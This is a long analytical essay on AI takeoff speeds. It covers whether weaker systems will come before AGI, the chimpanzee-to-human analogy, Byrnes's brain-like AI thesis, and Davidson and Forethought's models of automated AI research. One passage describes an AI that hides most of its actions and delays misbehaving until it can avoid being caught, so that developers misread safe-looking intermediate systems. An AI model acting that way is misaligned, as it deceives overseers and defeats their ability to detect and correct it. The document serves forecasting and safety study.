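Safety researchers care about intermediate systems mainly because they can learn from how those systems fail. In a 2019 interview, Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, argued that if AI develops gradually, it will fail in smaller ways before it can fail badly enough to cause human extinction, and that researchers will fix the causes of those earlier failures. This was his main reason for giving an "extremely rough" 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future.

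Shah knew that the second half of the argument was more controversial. Others expected developers to patch the visible symptom and release the system again. He pointed to unfairness in AI systems, which had prompted much research once people noticed it. His interviewers asked about failures that nobody recognizes, such as an AI that deceives its developers. Shah found it strange to think that no earlier system would be caught hiding information, though he admitted he had no particular argument to rule it out.

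Shah was later first author on the Google DeepMind paper, which turns this hope into a working assumption that general AI abilities will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data. If so, a safety team doesn't need methods that would work on arbitrarily powerful AI. It can prepare for the abilities it can foresee, test its methods on each new system and revise them. Occasional surprises are acceptable as long as they are small, rare and confined to narrow abilities.

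The assumption doesn't limit how fast AI can progress in calendar time. If AI systems start doing research and total research effort rises tenfold in a year, progress that year could be extremely rapid and still count as continuous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts this and concludes that AI will have to speed up safety work as well.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a similar change of mind. The company used to think of AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, which is why it initially withheld GPT-2, a 2019 language model. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with the first AGI as one point in that series, and it releases systems partly to learn from how people use and misuse them.

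The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a staff member's reply, *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. The reply objects that continuous progress need not be slow or safe. OpenAI expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and being able to predict an upheaval doesn't make it manageable. The reply also questions OpenAI's hope that a powerful AI will help solve the problem of controlling still more powerful ones. Nobody knows how capable an AI must be to do that, how capable it must be to cause a catastrophe, or whether there is a gap between the two. A series of weaker systems helps only if some of them are capable enough to help with control but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

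Weaker systems will also change the conditions under which people deal with AGI. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that earlier AI may have changed the world greatly by the time the biggest challenges arrive, so it is worth asking which changes will come first. Some of these changes could make safety harder. One commenter on Christiano's essay noted that a gradual path could produce many powerful AI systems at once, some of them unsafe, and that a safe system would have to compete with them. Christiano agreed that neither a slow nor a fast takeoff is strictly easier to handle.

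### Precursors that don't matter

In a long 2021 commentary on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems of some kind would come before AGI but denied that they had to matter. A reactor that almost sustained a chain reaction existed only an hour before the first one that did. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their famous aircraft, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. Yudkowsky argued that after any sudden change, people can look back and find something that developed continuously.

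Yudkowsky mainly disputed the second premise, that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as big an impact. A small improvement in technology can greatly increase ability, and a small increase in ability can greatly increase impact. A system with 19 of the 20 insights it needs may therefore have much less than 95% of the final system's ability. He asked where he could find the cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. These are good examples of what could happen, but he chose them because they fit, so they are weak evidence of how often it does.

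Laws and institutions could further reduce the effect of early systems. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly speeds up vaccination, because other steps take most of the time. Yudkowsky therefore expected world output to stay roughly on trend until an AI could bypass such obstacles.

His most troubling example for Shah's argument is an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing. It has good reason to wait before misbehaving, because it would probably be caught, whereas an AI that can hide everything has no such reason. Shah's argument needs AI systems to attempt deception while they are still bad at it, so that someone notices. If they attempt it only once they are good at it, developers will see the intermediate systems behave well and wrongly take this as a sign that their methods work.

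Christiano thought the outcome depended on when people build the first version of a technology. He thought they usually build it before it would be very important, and can then see its importance grow as it improves. In programming, he expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants," which would greatly speed up the work well before any takeoff.

He later suggested using revenue as evidence about takeoff speed. Suppose people who expect a fast takeoff think AI's yearly revenue before takeoff could peak anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. Revenue of $1 billion, his guess for general AI systems in 2023, would rule out a third of that range and shift the odds by a factor of 1.5 toward a slow takeoff. Revenue of $100 billion would rule out two thirds and shift the odds by a factor of three.

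The researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects a fast takeoff, rejected the calculation. He thought that language models were not early forms of AGI, so he could not predict their revenue from his theory of AGI, just as one cannot predict how quickly a radioactive element decays from the law of conservation of energy. Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must believe that weaker AI won't transform the world first, and so must expect its impact to stop growing at some level. He asked why $1 trillion should be possible and $10 trillion impossible. That seems a fair question, but someone who puts the limit near the top of the range can watch revenue grow for years without much reason to change their mind.

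## The case that the last step could be a large one

Byrnes could ignore AI's revenue because he thinks AGI will come from a different kind of system, one that earns almost nothing today. Others who expect a large last step hold versions of the same view. They accept that useful AI will exist before AGI, but doubt that it will be a slightly weaker version of AGI, because they expect it to lack something essential until shortly before AGI arrives.

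### A missing insight or a missing piece

AI could be missing a key insight, which the wiki article *Secret sauce for intelligence* calls the "secret sauce." It could also be missing a gear, the small final piece that makes the other parts work together. People easily confuse the two views because both end with AI becoming much better all at once.

The two views conflict with different premises of the five-step argument. If a key insight is still missing, premise 1 is false because one idea supplies most of what AGI needs, and premise 3 is false because at least one late advance adds a great deal. This is case B with the large advance near the end. Someone who expects a missing gear can accept premise 1, that AGI takes hundreds of advances of modest difficulty, but rejects premise 4, that systems with only some of the advances already work. The five-part ability in case C is an example of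 premise 4 failing. Both views are compatible with researchers making the easiest advances first.

Language models already do a lot of valuable work. This is evidence against a missing gear, at least if their parts are also parts of AGI. It is much weaker evidence against a missing insight, because a system can be very useful without the idea that would make it general.

Even if there is a key insight, it might not cause a jump. Researchers may already have it, as the article points out, and be refining it. Or they may find it while computers are still too slow for it to help much, in which case ability rises only as hardware gets cheaper. A jump requires the insight to come late, when the computing power to exploit it already exists.

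The article also quotes a skeptic describing a hybrid of the two views. In this hybrid, researchers collect simple, general tools until a few obvious combinations can do almost every job in the economy, and the team that finds the last tool gains an enormous advantage over everyone else. The skeptic disagreed with this view but conceded that nobody could easily prove either side wrong.

### The step from chimpanzees to humans

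Human evolution is the only known case of general intelligence appearing, so both views rely heavily on it. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second was followed by mathematics, nuclear weapons and spacecraft. If AI follows the same pattern, developers could scale up their systems several times with ordinary results, then get extraordinary results the next time they scale up.

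The change was also quick by evolutionary standards. Humans and chimpanzees split from their common ancestor about 7 million years ago, while animal life diversified some 500 million years ago, in the Cambrian period. If AI research, which started in 1955, followed the same proportions, the step from chimpanzee-level to human-level AI would take about a year. The essay rightly calls this comparison forced, since nothing links the pace of evolution to the pace of AI research.

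Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for science or technology, and a chimpanzee's daily life depends very little on the abilities that later gave humans their advantage. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at technology, but evolution wasn't selecting for them. In his words, evolution "changes continuously on the narrow metric it is optimizing," and it can change very fast on others. Developers do select for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise more steadily. The essay compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. Sales shoot up when it finally opens one, but few companies would have waited so long.

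If simple changes could have turned chimpanzees into engineers, as this reply implies, then simple changes with enormous effects exist, and a gradual path depends on developers finding the equivalent changes to AI early.

Yudkowsky answered that evolution didn't select humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brain happened to be general enough to do nuclear engineering too. He accepted that the path should look somewhat different when developers aim for generality directly, but he didn't think this made it likely that an AI with most of a human's generality and only a small part of the impact would come first.

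The AI researcher Richard Ngo divided Christiano's reply into two claims. One is that simple changes would have made other animals much better at accumulating culture, meaning knowledge that each generation passes on and adds to. The other is that people will keep pursuing all the simple but powerful changes to AI. Ngo gave the first claim a 50% chance of being true and the second 30%. If the two are independent, the reply has only a 15% chance of being right. A reader asked why Ngo had then moved only slightly toward expecting a fast takeoff. Ngo answered that, several layers into an argument, he was no longer confident that it was about the right thing. That seems reasonable, because the 15% applies only to one reply to one analogy, and most of Christiano's case doesn't depend on the analogy.

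For the claim about animals, Ngo considered why chimpanzees have so little culture. One possibility is that culture isn't worth much until animals copy each other accurately. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for about 10 rounds of copying on average. At 95% it lasts for 20, and at 99% for 100. Small improvements in memory or attention could then make culture suddenly worthwhile, whatever evolution was selecting for. The arithmetic is close to that of case D, and one commenter raised the matching objection that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can pass on may grow gradually even if each skill catches on abruptly. Ngo thought this was a good point, but expected accuracy to matter more when skills build on one another.

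A second explanation, which favors Christiano, is that culture needs at least two participants. A talent for speech is useless without a listener, and evolution acts mostly on individuals. Ngo gave this explanation 45%, slightly more than the 40% he gave the first. He put the remaining 15% on a third, that cultural skills are too complex to evolve until other mental skills are in place. The third explanation would count against a gradual path, because an AI with the prerequisite skills might also pick up an important new one very quickly.

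Ngo's doubts about people are more directly relevant to AI. Neural networks are the basis of modern AI, but researchers largely dismissed them for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their book *Perceptrons*. Such oversights may matter more as computing power grows. Suppose a new method is twice as good as the old one on today's computers, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. If researchers overlook it until they have a thousand times as much, it will be 16 times as good as the old method when they find it. Ngo also considered the opposite possibility, that more computing power makes up for missing insights and smooths out progress. He was unsure which applies to AI, but thought the first had become more plausible.

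Developers may also select for usefulness less directly than Christiano suggests. A company wants a useful product, but it trains its model on whatever it can measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word. Ngo gave the example of GPT-3, a 2020 language model whose builders trained it on an easily measured task and hoped its skills would carry over to others. If AGI comes about this way, its most important abilities could be side effects of training, much as the ability to do science was a side effect of human evolution.

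Shah, who took part in the discussion, thought Ngo was wrong to treat evolution and developers as comparably short-sighted. Evolution was never selecting for culture, so it hadn't tried to produce culture and failed. A physicist who needs abstract algebra for a new project may learn it very fast. Anyone who tracked only the algebra would see a sudden leap, even though the physicist's progress in physics was steady.

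Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that seem closest to building a technological civilization. Shah expected the monkeys' progress to be much smoother than humans' was, while Ngo leaned slightly toward expecting it to be similar. Since nobody can run the experiment, Christiano's reply weakens the evidence from evolution but doesn't turn it into evidence for a gradual path.

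### Byrnes's case for a new kind of AI

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the most detailed recent argument that AGI still needs a missing insight. ("Foom" is slang for an AI's very sudden rise to superintelligence.) Byrnes believes language models will never become AGI, whatever developers add to them, because they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence." He still held this view in mid-2026.

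Byrnes's evidence that such a core exists is the human brain. He regards the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as more or less a single learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units. The genome has to contain the plan for the whole brain, and it holds only about 750 megabytes according to *Secret sauce for intelligence*. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and none has led to a simulation with practical uses. Byrnes concludes that at least one extremely powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

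His forecasts for what happens after its discovery are extreme, even for this debate. He thinks such an AI could run at human level on something like a single gaming graphics card, and that training it could take a thousandth of the computing power that went into language models in 2022. He expects 0 to 30 person-years of research between its first impressive result and superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of research in two years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, has millions of person-years in the same gap. Byrnes expects the gap to last two years or less, and doesn't rule out a single training run passing both points in the same week.

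The figure is so low because Byrnes expects most of the work to come earlier. Language models imitate human text, which gives them useful abilities quickly but makes it hard to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He thinks any obstacle that could keep such an AI from superintelligence would also have kept it from doing valuable intellectual work, so its developers would have removed those obstacles before it did anything impressive.

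Few people will care about the new approach until it can do something that language models can't. As language models improve, this standard rises, and less of the path to superintelligence remains after the new approach meets it. Better language models could therefore make the last step look more sudden, even if the new approach improves at the same rate.

Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on AI improving itself, and he thinks Yudkowsky has put too much weight on self-improvement. An AI that is excellent at AI research would already have the general ability to figure things out, so the critical step would have happened before self-improvement began.

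Christiano argues that a clumsy but useful version of an AI would appear early, because developers could use speed, size and copying to compensate for its other weaknesses. Byrnes replies that any smooth path would need a bottleneck that lets the AI do impressive work but keeps it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one.

### Easy gains in a neglected approach

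Such an algorithm could exist even though nobody in this crowded field has found it, because some ideas are simple in hindsight and still take a very long time to find. Byrnes grants that very profitable technologies seldom make sudden leaps that could have come many years earlier, but he offers a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also compares the missing algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize.

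AI systems might also find the missing algorithm before people do. Byrnes expected language models to remain research tools, like search engines and programming software, but they have since produced new results in mathematics, so his expectation looks less safe than it did in 2025. He added that being wrong wouldn't matter much to him, because his concern is what happens after the discovery. Who makes the discovery does matter for the five-step argument, because if language models make it, systems clearly weaker than AGI will have been doing important scientific work before AGI arrives. That would more than satisfy the weak reading of the argument's conclusion.

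A 2022 forum reply to Christiano explains how a crowded field can still have easy gains left. It distinguishes approaches that receive a large share of the field's attention and money from those that don't. In a popular approach, researchers soon pick the low-hanging fruit, after which progress comes in small steps and the best systems use about as much computing power as anyone can afford. In a neglected approach, the low-hanging fruit remains, so a small group could make a series of important advances almost unnoticed and end up with a superhuman AGI that a university's computers could train.

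This uses the low-hanging-fruit model to argue for a burst. The total number of people working on AI is irrelevant if nearly all of them work on language models. Kosoy's objection about the borders of a field raises the same difficulty, and the reply adds a reason to draw the borders narrowly. An improvement to language models may not help a system that learns in a different way, so years of effort on one approach can leave the easy gains in another still to be found.

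Byrnes takes the idea further in *Foom & Doom 1*. An engineer working on the new approach could spend a month either preparing the current version for customers or making obvious improvements. Byrnes thinks engineers will choose the improvements, because many easy gains will be available and the research will be cheap enough that there is little pressure to earn money. The weaker versions would then exist for a time, but only inside one laboratory, and perhaps only as test runs.

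Cheaper hardware makes neglected approaches easier to explore. One commenter under the essay estimated that a training run using roughly as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. Many small teams could then afford to try unusual ideas at full scale. Another commenter objected that neuroscience is an old field that hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, and that a failure of language models wouldn't bring the discovery any closer.

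The forum reply drew a different objection. Its author had expected AGI to come from agents that learn by trial and error and plan with a model of the world, and had seen language models as a separate, less dangerous path. Someone answered that developers would turn language models into agents that reason step by step, and improve them with advances in trial-and-error learning. That has largely happened. Popular approaches can adopt ideas from neglected ones, and each idea they adopt leaves fewer that could produce a surprising advance from outside the mainstream.

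### Objections to Byrnes's case

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made several objections in a comment under Byrnes's essay. He isn't committed to language models as the path to AGI, but he expects weaker versions of any new approach to come first, probably combined with language models, so that they merge into existing trends. He expects someone to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, using a much larger cluster of computers, well over a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

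Greenblatt suggests that the missing bottleneck is efficiency. Early versions of the new algorithm might need a thousand times as much computing power as the brain to match top experts, and closing that gap would take a while. Byrnes's own figures make this fairly plausible. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a thousand times 2 × 10²². A version of the new algorithm that was a thousand times less efficient would therefore need only as much computation as GPT-4 did, which the largest companies can easily supply. The weaker version would then come years earlier if one of those companies recognized the idea while it was still inefficient. If they all used their computers for language models instead, it might never be built.

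Greenblatt also argued that a simple core could still take a long time to develop. He thought a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, even though the models took many years of research. Byrnes asked what those years had consisted of, then published his own answer in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimated that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer (the design behind nearly all language models), had made training only about ten times as efficient since 2018. He drew on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), whose small-scale experiments on key innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain.

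Byrnes took this as modest support for his view that researchers get close to the best version of a method quickly, and that language models kept improving mainly for other reasons, such as better data and more computing power. He thinks a brain-like AI would depend on those much less. He admitted that he had no experience training language models and that one case study isn't strong evidence. One could also accept his estimate but draw a different lesson. The learning algorithm may have matured early, but language models still went through years of intermediate versions because an efficient algorithm alone didn't make them useful.

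On AlphaZero, Greenblatt replied that programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and that imitating human players had produced decent Go programs early on. He estimated that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from the level of a skilled amateur to far above the best human, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations of human skill. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore added 2 to 4 standard deviations. For AI in general, he expected a tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 near the level of top humans. If that rate applied throughout, the full gain would take nearly 40,000 times the computing power, which would leave a lot of room for intermediate systems.

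Byrnes suggested that language models correspond to the older Go programs, and that the new approach corresponds to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that the older programs played fairly well, so by analogy language models would do a large share of human work before the new approach overtook them. That would be a very different world from one in which superintelligence appears with no warning.

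They also disagreed about whether developers could smooth the path by training the new AI partly on human text. Byrnes thought this would hold the AI back, because a person who hears a confusing remark asks what it means, and a habit of repeating the remark instead would get in the way of understanding it. Greenblatt said the question was whether developers could find some way to benefit from human data, not whether a brain would. That seems likely, given how much they have gained from such data so far.

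Another commenter argued against Byrnes that evolution keeps only changes that help immediately, so the brain must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. There might be 20 of them, and the genome has room for that many. Researchers might find a few, build an early form of AGI, and then spend a long time finding the rest. The commenter acknowledged that one of the 20 could still account for most of the value.

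A third participant replied that the order of discovery matters. Engineers developed the steam engine gradually, through a series of simpler engines that all worked. But someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain would be in the same position. This is the best argument in the discussion for a missing gear, because it explains how an ability that evolved gradually could still appear suddenly when people rebuild it. But it applies only if AGI comes from copying the brain, which most of the field isn't trying to do.

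Byrnes answered that early versions may well work badly, but will be too poor to impress anyone until the last 30 person-years or so. The commenter with the 20 innovations had asked why the long stretch of work should all come before that point rather than partly after it. Byrnes's argument about shared obstacles is a reason to expect all of it beforehand, but he has no example of a technology as broad as AGI that developed this way.

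One commenter also objected that the simple core may not exist. Several designs unlike the transformer match its performance without clearly beating it, which suggested to the commenter that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. On this view, people imagine that the brain uses a simpler algorithm mainly because they don't know how the brain works, whereas they can see the untidy details of a language model.

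The two sides disagree less about how long takeoff would last than their descriptions suggest. One critic's "slower" takeoff would last from about six months to a few years, which overlaps with Byrnes's range of zero to two years. They disagree more about whether the systems in that period will be powerful and widely used, or obscure until the end.

### New designs and continuous performance

Thane Ruthenis, who also expects AGI to come from something other than today's language models, argued in a 2025 online exchange that inventors, unlike evolution, have to leap between separate designs. Nobody reached the airplane by adjusting carriages, or the nuclear bomb by adjusting TNT. Evolution and neural network training can get from a poor design to an excellent one through small steps that each help, because they make changes to a common material, DNA in one case and the numbers inside a network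 in the other, and inventors have no such material.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, replied that progress can be continuous even if the space of designs isn't, as long as there are many sources of improvement that add up and each is small once the low-hanging fruit is gone. Kwa's example was a contest to train a small language model quickly, in which 21 innovations had together made training 15 times faster. Large AI projects have even more sources of improvement, because they can also change the data and the hardware.

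Ruthenis responded that small gains within one design don't prevent a different design from replacing it. The horse was the best personal transport until the car replaced it, but nobody invented the car by improving horses. The car did develop in small steps, but through machines that weren't the best transport of their day. Ruthenis expected AGI to arrive in the same way, from a line of research that is now out of favor, and to look continuous only in retrospect.

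Kwa agreed with Ruthenis that new lineages often replace old ones, but distinguished this from a jump in performance. He noted that early cars were only a little better than horses, and that the first mechanical refrigerators contaminated their ice with ammonia. Ruthenis found the pattern interesting and explained it much as Christiano had in the exchange with Kosoy. A new kind of technology starts out worse than the old kind and enters the market as soon as it is slightly better. Performance is therefore continuous at the moment of replacement, even though the design has changed completely.

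Ruthenis and Kwa disagreed about how steeply performance would rise afterward. Ruthenis had predicted that a new design could lead to an AI takeover within about a year, sometime in the 2030s. Kwa calculated that this would require about eight years' worth of progress in a single year, and noted that the trend in language models had steepened by less than a factor of two around the arrival of the transformer. Kwa guessed that a new design might appear in 2027, overtake transformers in 2029, and then speed up progress by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Ruthenis preferred to reason about how AGI itself would work rather than settle the matter by comparison with other technologies.

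A change of lineage would be a problem for safety researchers even if Kwa is right about performance. They hope to learn from how weaker systems fail, but years of experience with lame horses would not have taught anyone much about engine trouble. If AGI belongs to a new lineage, researchers will have to learn about it from early versions of the new design, which may be in use only briefly, rather than from the language models that people have studied for years.

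## The case that progress will be continuous but fast

Early versions of a new kind of AI might be in use only briefly, and so might the last few language models before AGI. If these systems do enough of the research on their successors, each one could be out of date within months or weeks, even without a sudden jump in capability.

### Davidson's model from 2023

Tom Davidson built an early model of this kind for Open Philanthropy and explained its implications in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). The model centers on effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. A company that buys ten times as many chips and halves the computation its software needs has twenty times as much effective compute. The model assumes that AI ability rises smoothly with effective compute, so it estimates how fast progress could be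 without jumps but can't show that jumps won't happen.

Davidson measured takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of it. His best guess was that the second would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first. That increase would take nearly six years if effective compute on the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, and two years if it grew a hundredfold a year. Davidson thought growth would probably be faster than fivefold and might reach a hundredfold.

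Some of that speed would come from AI itself. By the time AI could do 20% of cognitive work in the economy, Davidson expected it to be doing 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, which would make the research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The effect would grow as AI took over more tasks, and in simulations it shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. His median estimate for the length of takeoff was about three years, with a 25% chance of less than one year and a 20% chance of more than ten.

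The 10,000-fold gap is mostly a judgment, and Davidson gave reasons why it could be much smaller or larger. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and training a model three times as large takes about ten times as much compute. If chimpanzees couldn't do 20% of human work, the gap might be only tenfold. But people may have used methods nowhere near AGI to automate more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most workers farmed. AI could likewise reach 20% through memory and speed, then take far longer to automate the rest.

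The three-year estimate is for what AI could do. Davidson expected actual use to take about ten years to spread from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, provided that AI remained aligned with human aims. AGI would then exist well before the economy had absorbed earlier systems.

Parts of this forecast are now out of date. In 2023, Davidson doubted that AI could readily do even 1% of cognitive work and thought AGI unlikely by 2030. He also gave a 30% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of AI research to all of it in less than three years, and a 70% chance that this would take less than ten. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic, cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in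 March 2026 to 26% in August. The period Davidson was trying to estimate may already have begun, though these figures measure one company's actual use of AI rather than what AI could readily do.

Later models focus less on the gap between 20% and 100% and more on what happens once AI does the research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop could be the fastest, because developers can use better software almost at once, while new chips need factories that take years to build.

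### The research equation

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the software loop with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of its software, so the same computers can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, two copies need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four copies need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the number of copies keeps doubling.

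Now suppose the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes four and a half. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months. If this pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so the model must break down before then. Improvements get harder to find in both versions, but in this one the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

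The general equation for software efficiency A and research effort R is

growth rate of A ∝ R^γ × A^(−β)

The exponent γ measures how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. If researchers duplicate each other's work, doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress, and γ is below 1. The exponent β measures how fast the easy gains run out. When β is 1, doubling software efficiency halves the growth rate from a fixed amount of effort. The low-hanging-fruit model amounts to the claim that β is greater than zero.

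As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers, R rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same machines run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(γ−β), so it increases over time if γ > β, or equivalently if r = γ/β is greater than 1. This ratio, the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

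Each doubling takes 2^(β−γ) times as long as the one before. The table sets β to 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes a month. Forethought's rough estimate is close to this: a doubling would take a month or two when AI first takes over all the research, compared with about six months when Forethought made the estimate.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
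|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 30 months | 6.5 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months | 1 month |
| 1.3 | 81% as long | 4.7 months | 5 days |

Easy gains run out equally fast in all three rows, so diminishing returns don't by themselves guarantee a slow takeoff. An r below 1 doesn't guarantee one either. At r = 0.7, software still takes only two and a half years to double in efficiency ten times, which makes it about a thousand times as efficient. Much of the speed comes from the size of the first AI workforce. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

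Setting β to 1 makes the rows easy to compare, but it makes r = 1.3 a little unrealistic, because γ must then also be 1.3, and doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. If γ is 1 instead, each doubling takes 15% less time than the last at r = 1.3, and 35% more at r = 0.7. The 35% increase matches Forethought's figures, in which successive doublings at r = 0.7 take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how sharply.

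The equation also assumes that AI can do every kind of research. If AI finds only the shallow improvements, as the agents in Cunningham and Shetty's account did, a larger AI workforce won't make up for the growing difficulty of the rest.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over their work by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort. If efficiency doubles every nine months and effort every 12.6 months, r is about 1.4.

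Forethought reports that figure as Epoch AI's median estimate for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought gives image recognition more weight because it is closer to cutting-edge AI. But even for image recognition, Epoch AI measured the efficiency of training a system, while the size of an AI workforce depends on the efficiency of running one.

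Eth and Davidson then adjusted for improvements that these figures miss. Better ways of using a trained model multiply the gains from better training, and some advances give AI new abilities instead of reducing the computing power needed for old ones. They thought each might raise r by up to a factor of two, so their best guess for r was between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the supply of computing power stops growing. These adjustments are educated guesses, and the final range covers outcomes from a marked slowdown to explosive growth.

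More recent estimates haven't settled the matter. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, rely mainly on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

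In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that r is about 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The result is very sensitive to the assumed efficiency gain. The estimates they list include an annual gain of 2.5 times for the main phase of training at the largest scale and ten times for all AI software, which would put r at about 0.8 and 2.1 respectively if research effort still tripled.

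Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI already helps enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration while people still do part of the research. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Making software about 2.7 times more efficient adds around 6.5 points, so each point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. From engineers' reports of their own productivity, they estimate that each point has added roughly 9% since coding agents appeared. That is below the threshold but has been rising, and such self-reports are hard to interpret.

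Whatever r is now, it can't stay above 1 forever. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, returns get worse as software approaches the limit of what a given amount of hardware can do. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. If r stayed at 1.3 for ten doublings and then collapsed, software would still be a thousand times as efficient as when AI took over the research. In the example above, that would take less than five months.

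### Whether experiments need too much computing power

AI researchers spend a lot of their time running experiments on expensive computers, and the equation leaves this out by making R rise in proportion to A. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A million AI researchers may achieve little if they all have to share the same limited computing power.

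Suppose labor and experiments contribute equally to research effort, so that R is the square root of their product. A hundred times as many AI researchers on the same computers would then raise R only tenfold, and an r of 1.4 would have the same effect as an r of 0.7. If every idea needs its own experiment, extra researchers add almost nothing once the computers are fully in use, except perhaps by choosing better ideas.

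In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labor and computing power to try to measure how well one can replace the other in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they both helped write, calls the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion, according to Chan and colleagues.

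Suppose software becomes twice as efficient. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability, each experiment takes half as much computing power, so the same machines can run twice as many. Experiments then keep up with labor, and the bottleneck disappears. But if researchers have to test ideas on models close to the best available, the models they need become more capable with every improvement. Each experiment then takes as much computing power as before, and the number of experiments stays the same.

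Forethought's main reply is that researchers can learn a great deal about large models from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on improvements that need little computing power, such as better tools and instructions for existing models. These replies are plausible, but GPT-4 extended known methods, and it could be much harder to predict how a new method will work at a scale nobody has tried.

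Forethought also raises a problem for its own case that follows from the low-hanging-fruit model. In the past, computing power kept growing, so researchers could look for algorithms that worked only at the new scale, and each generation of hardware may have brought a new set of easy gains. With fixed hardware, AI researchers would have to keep searching at the same scale, and r could be much lower than the historical record suggests. This problem seems to deserve more attention than it usually gets, because every estimate of r comes from years when computing power was growing quickly.

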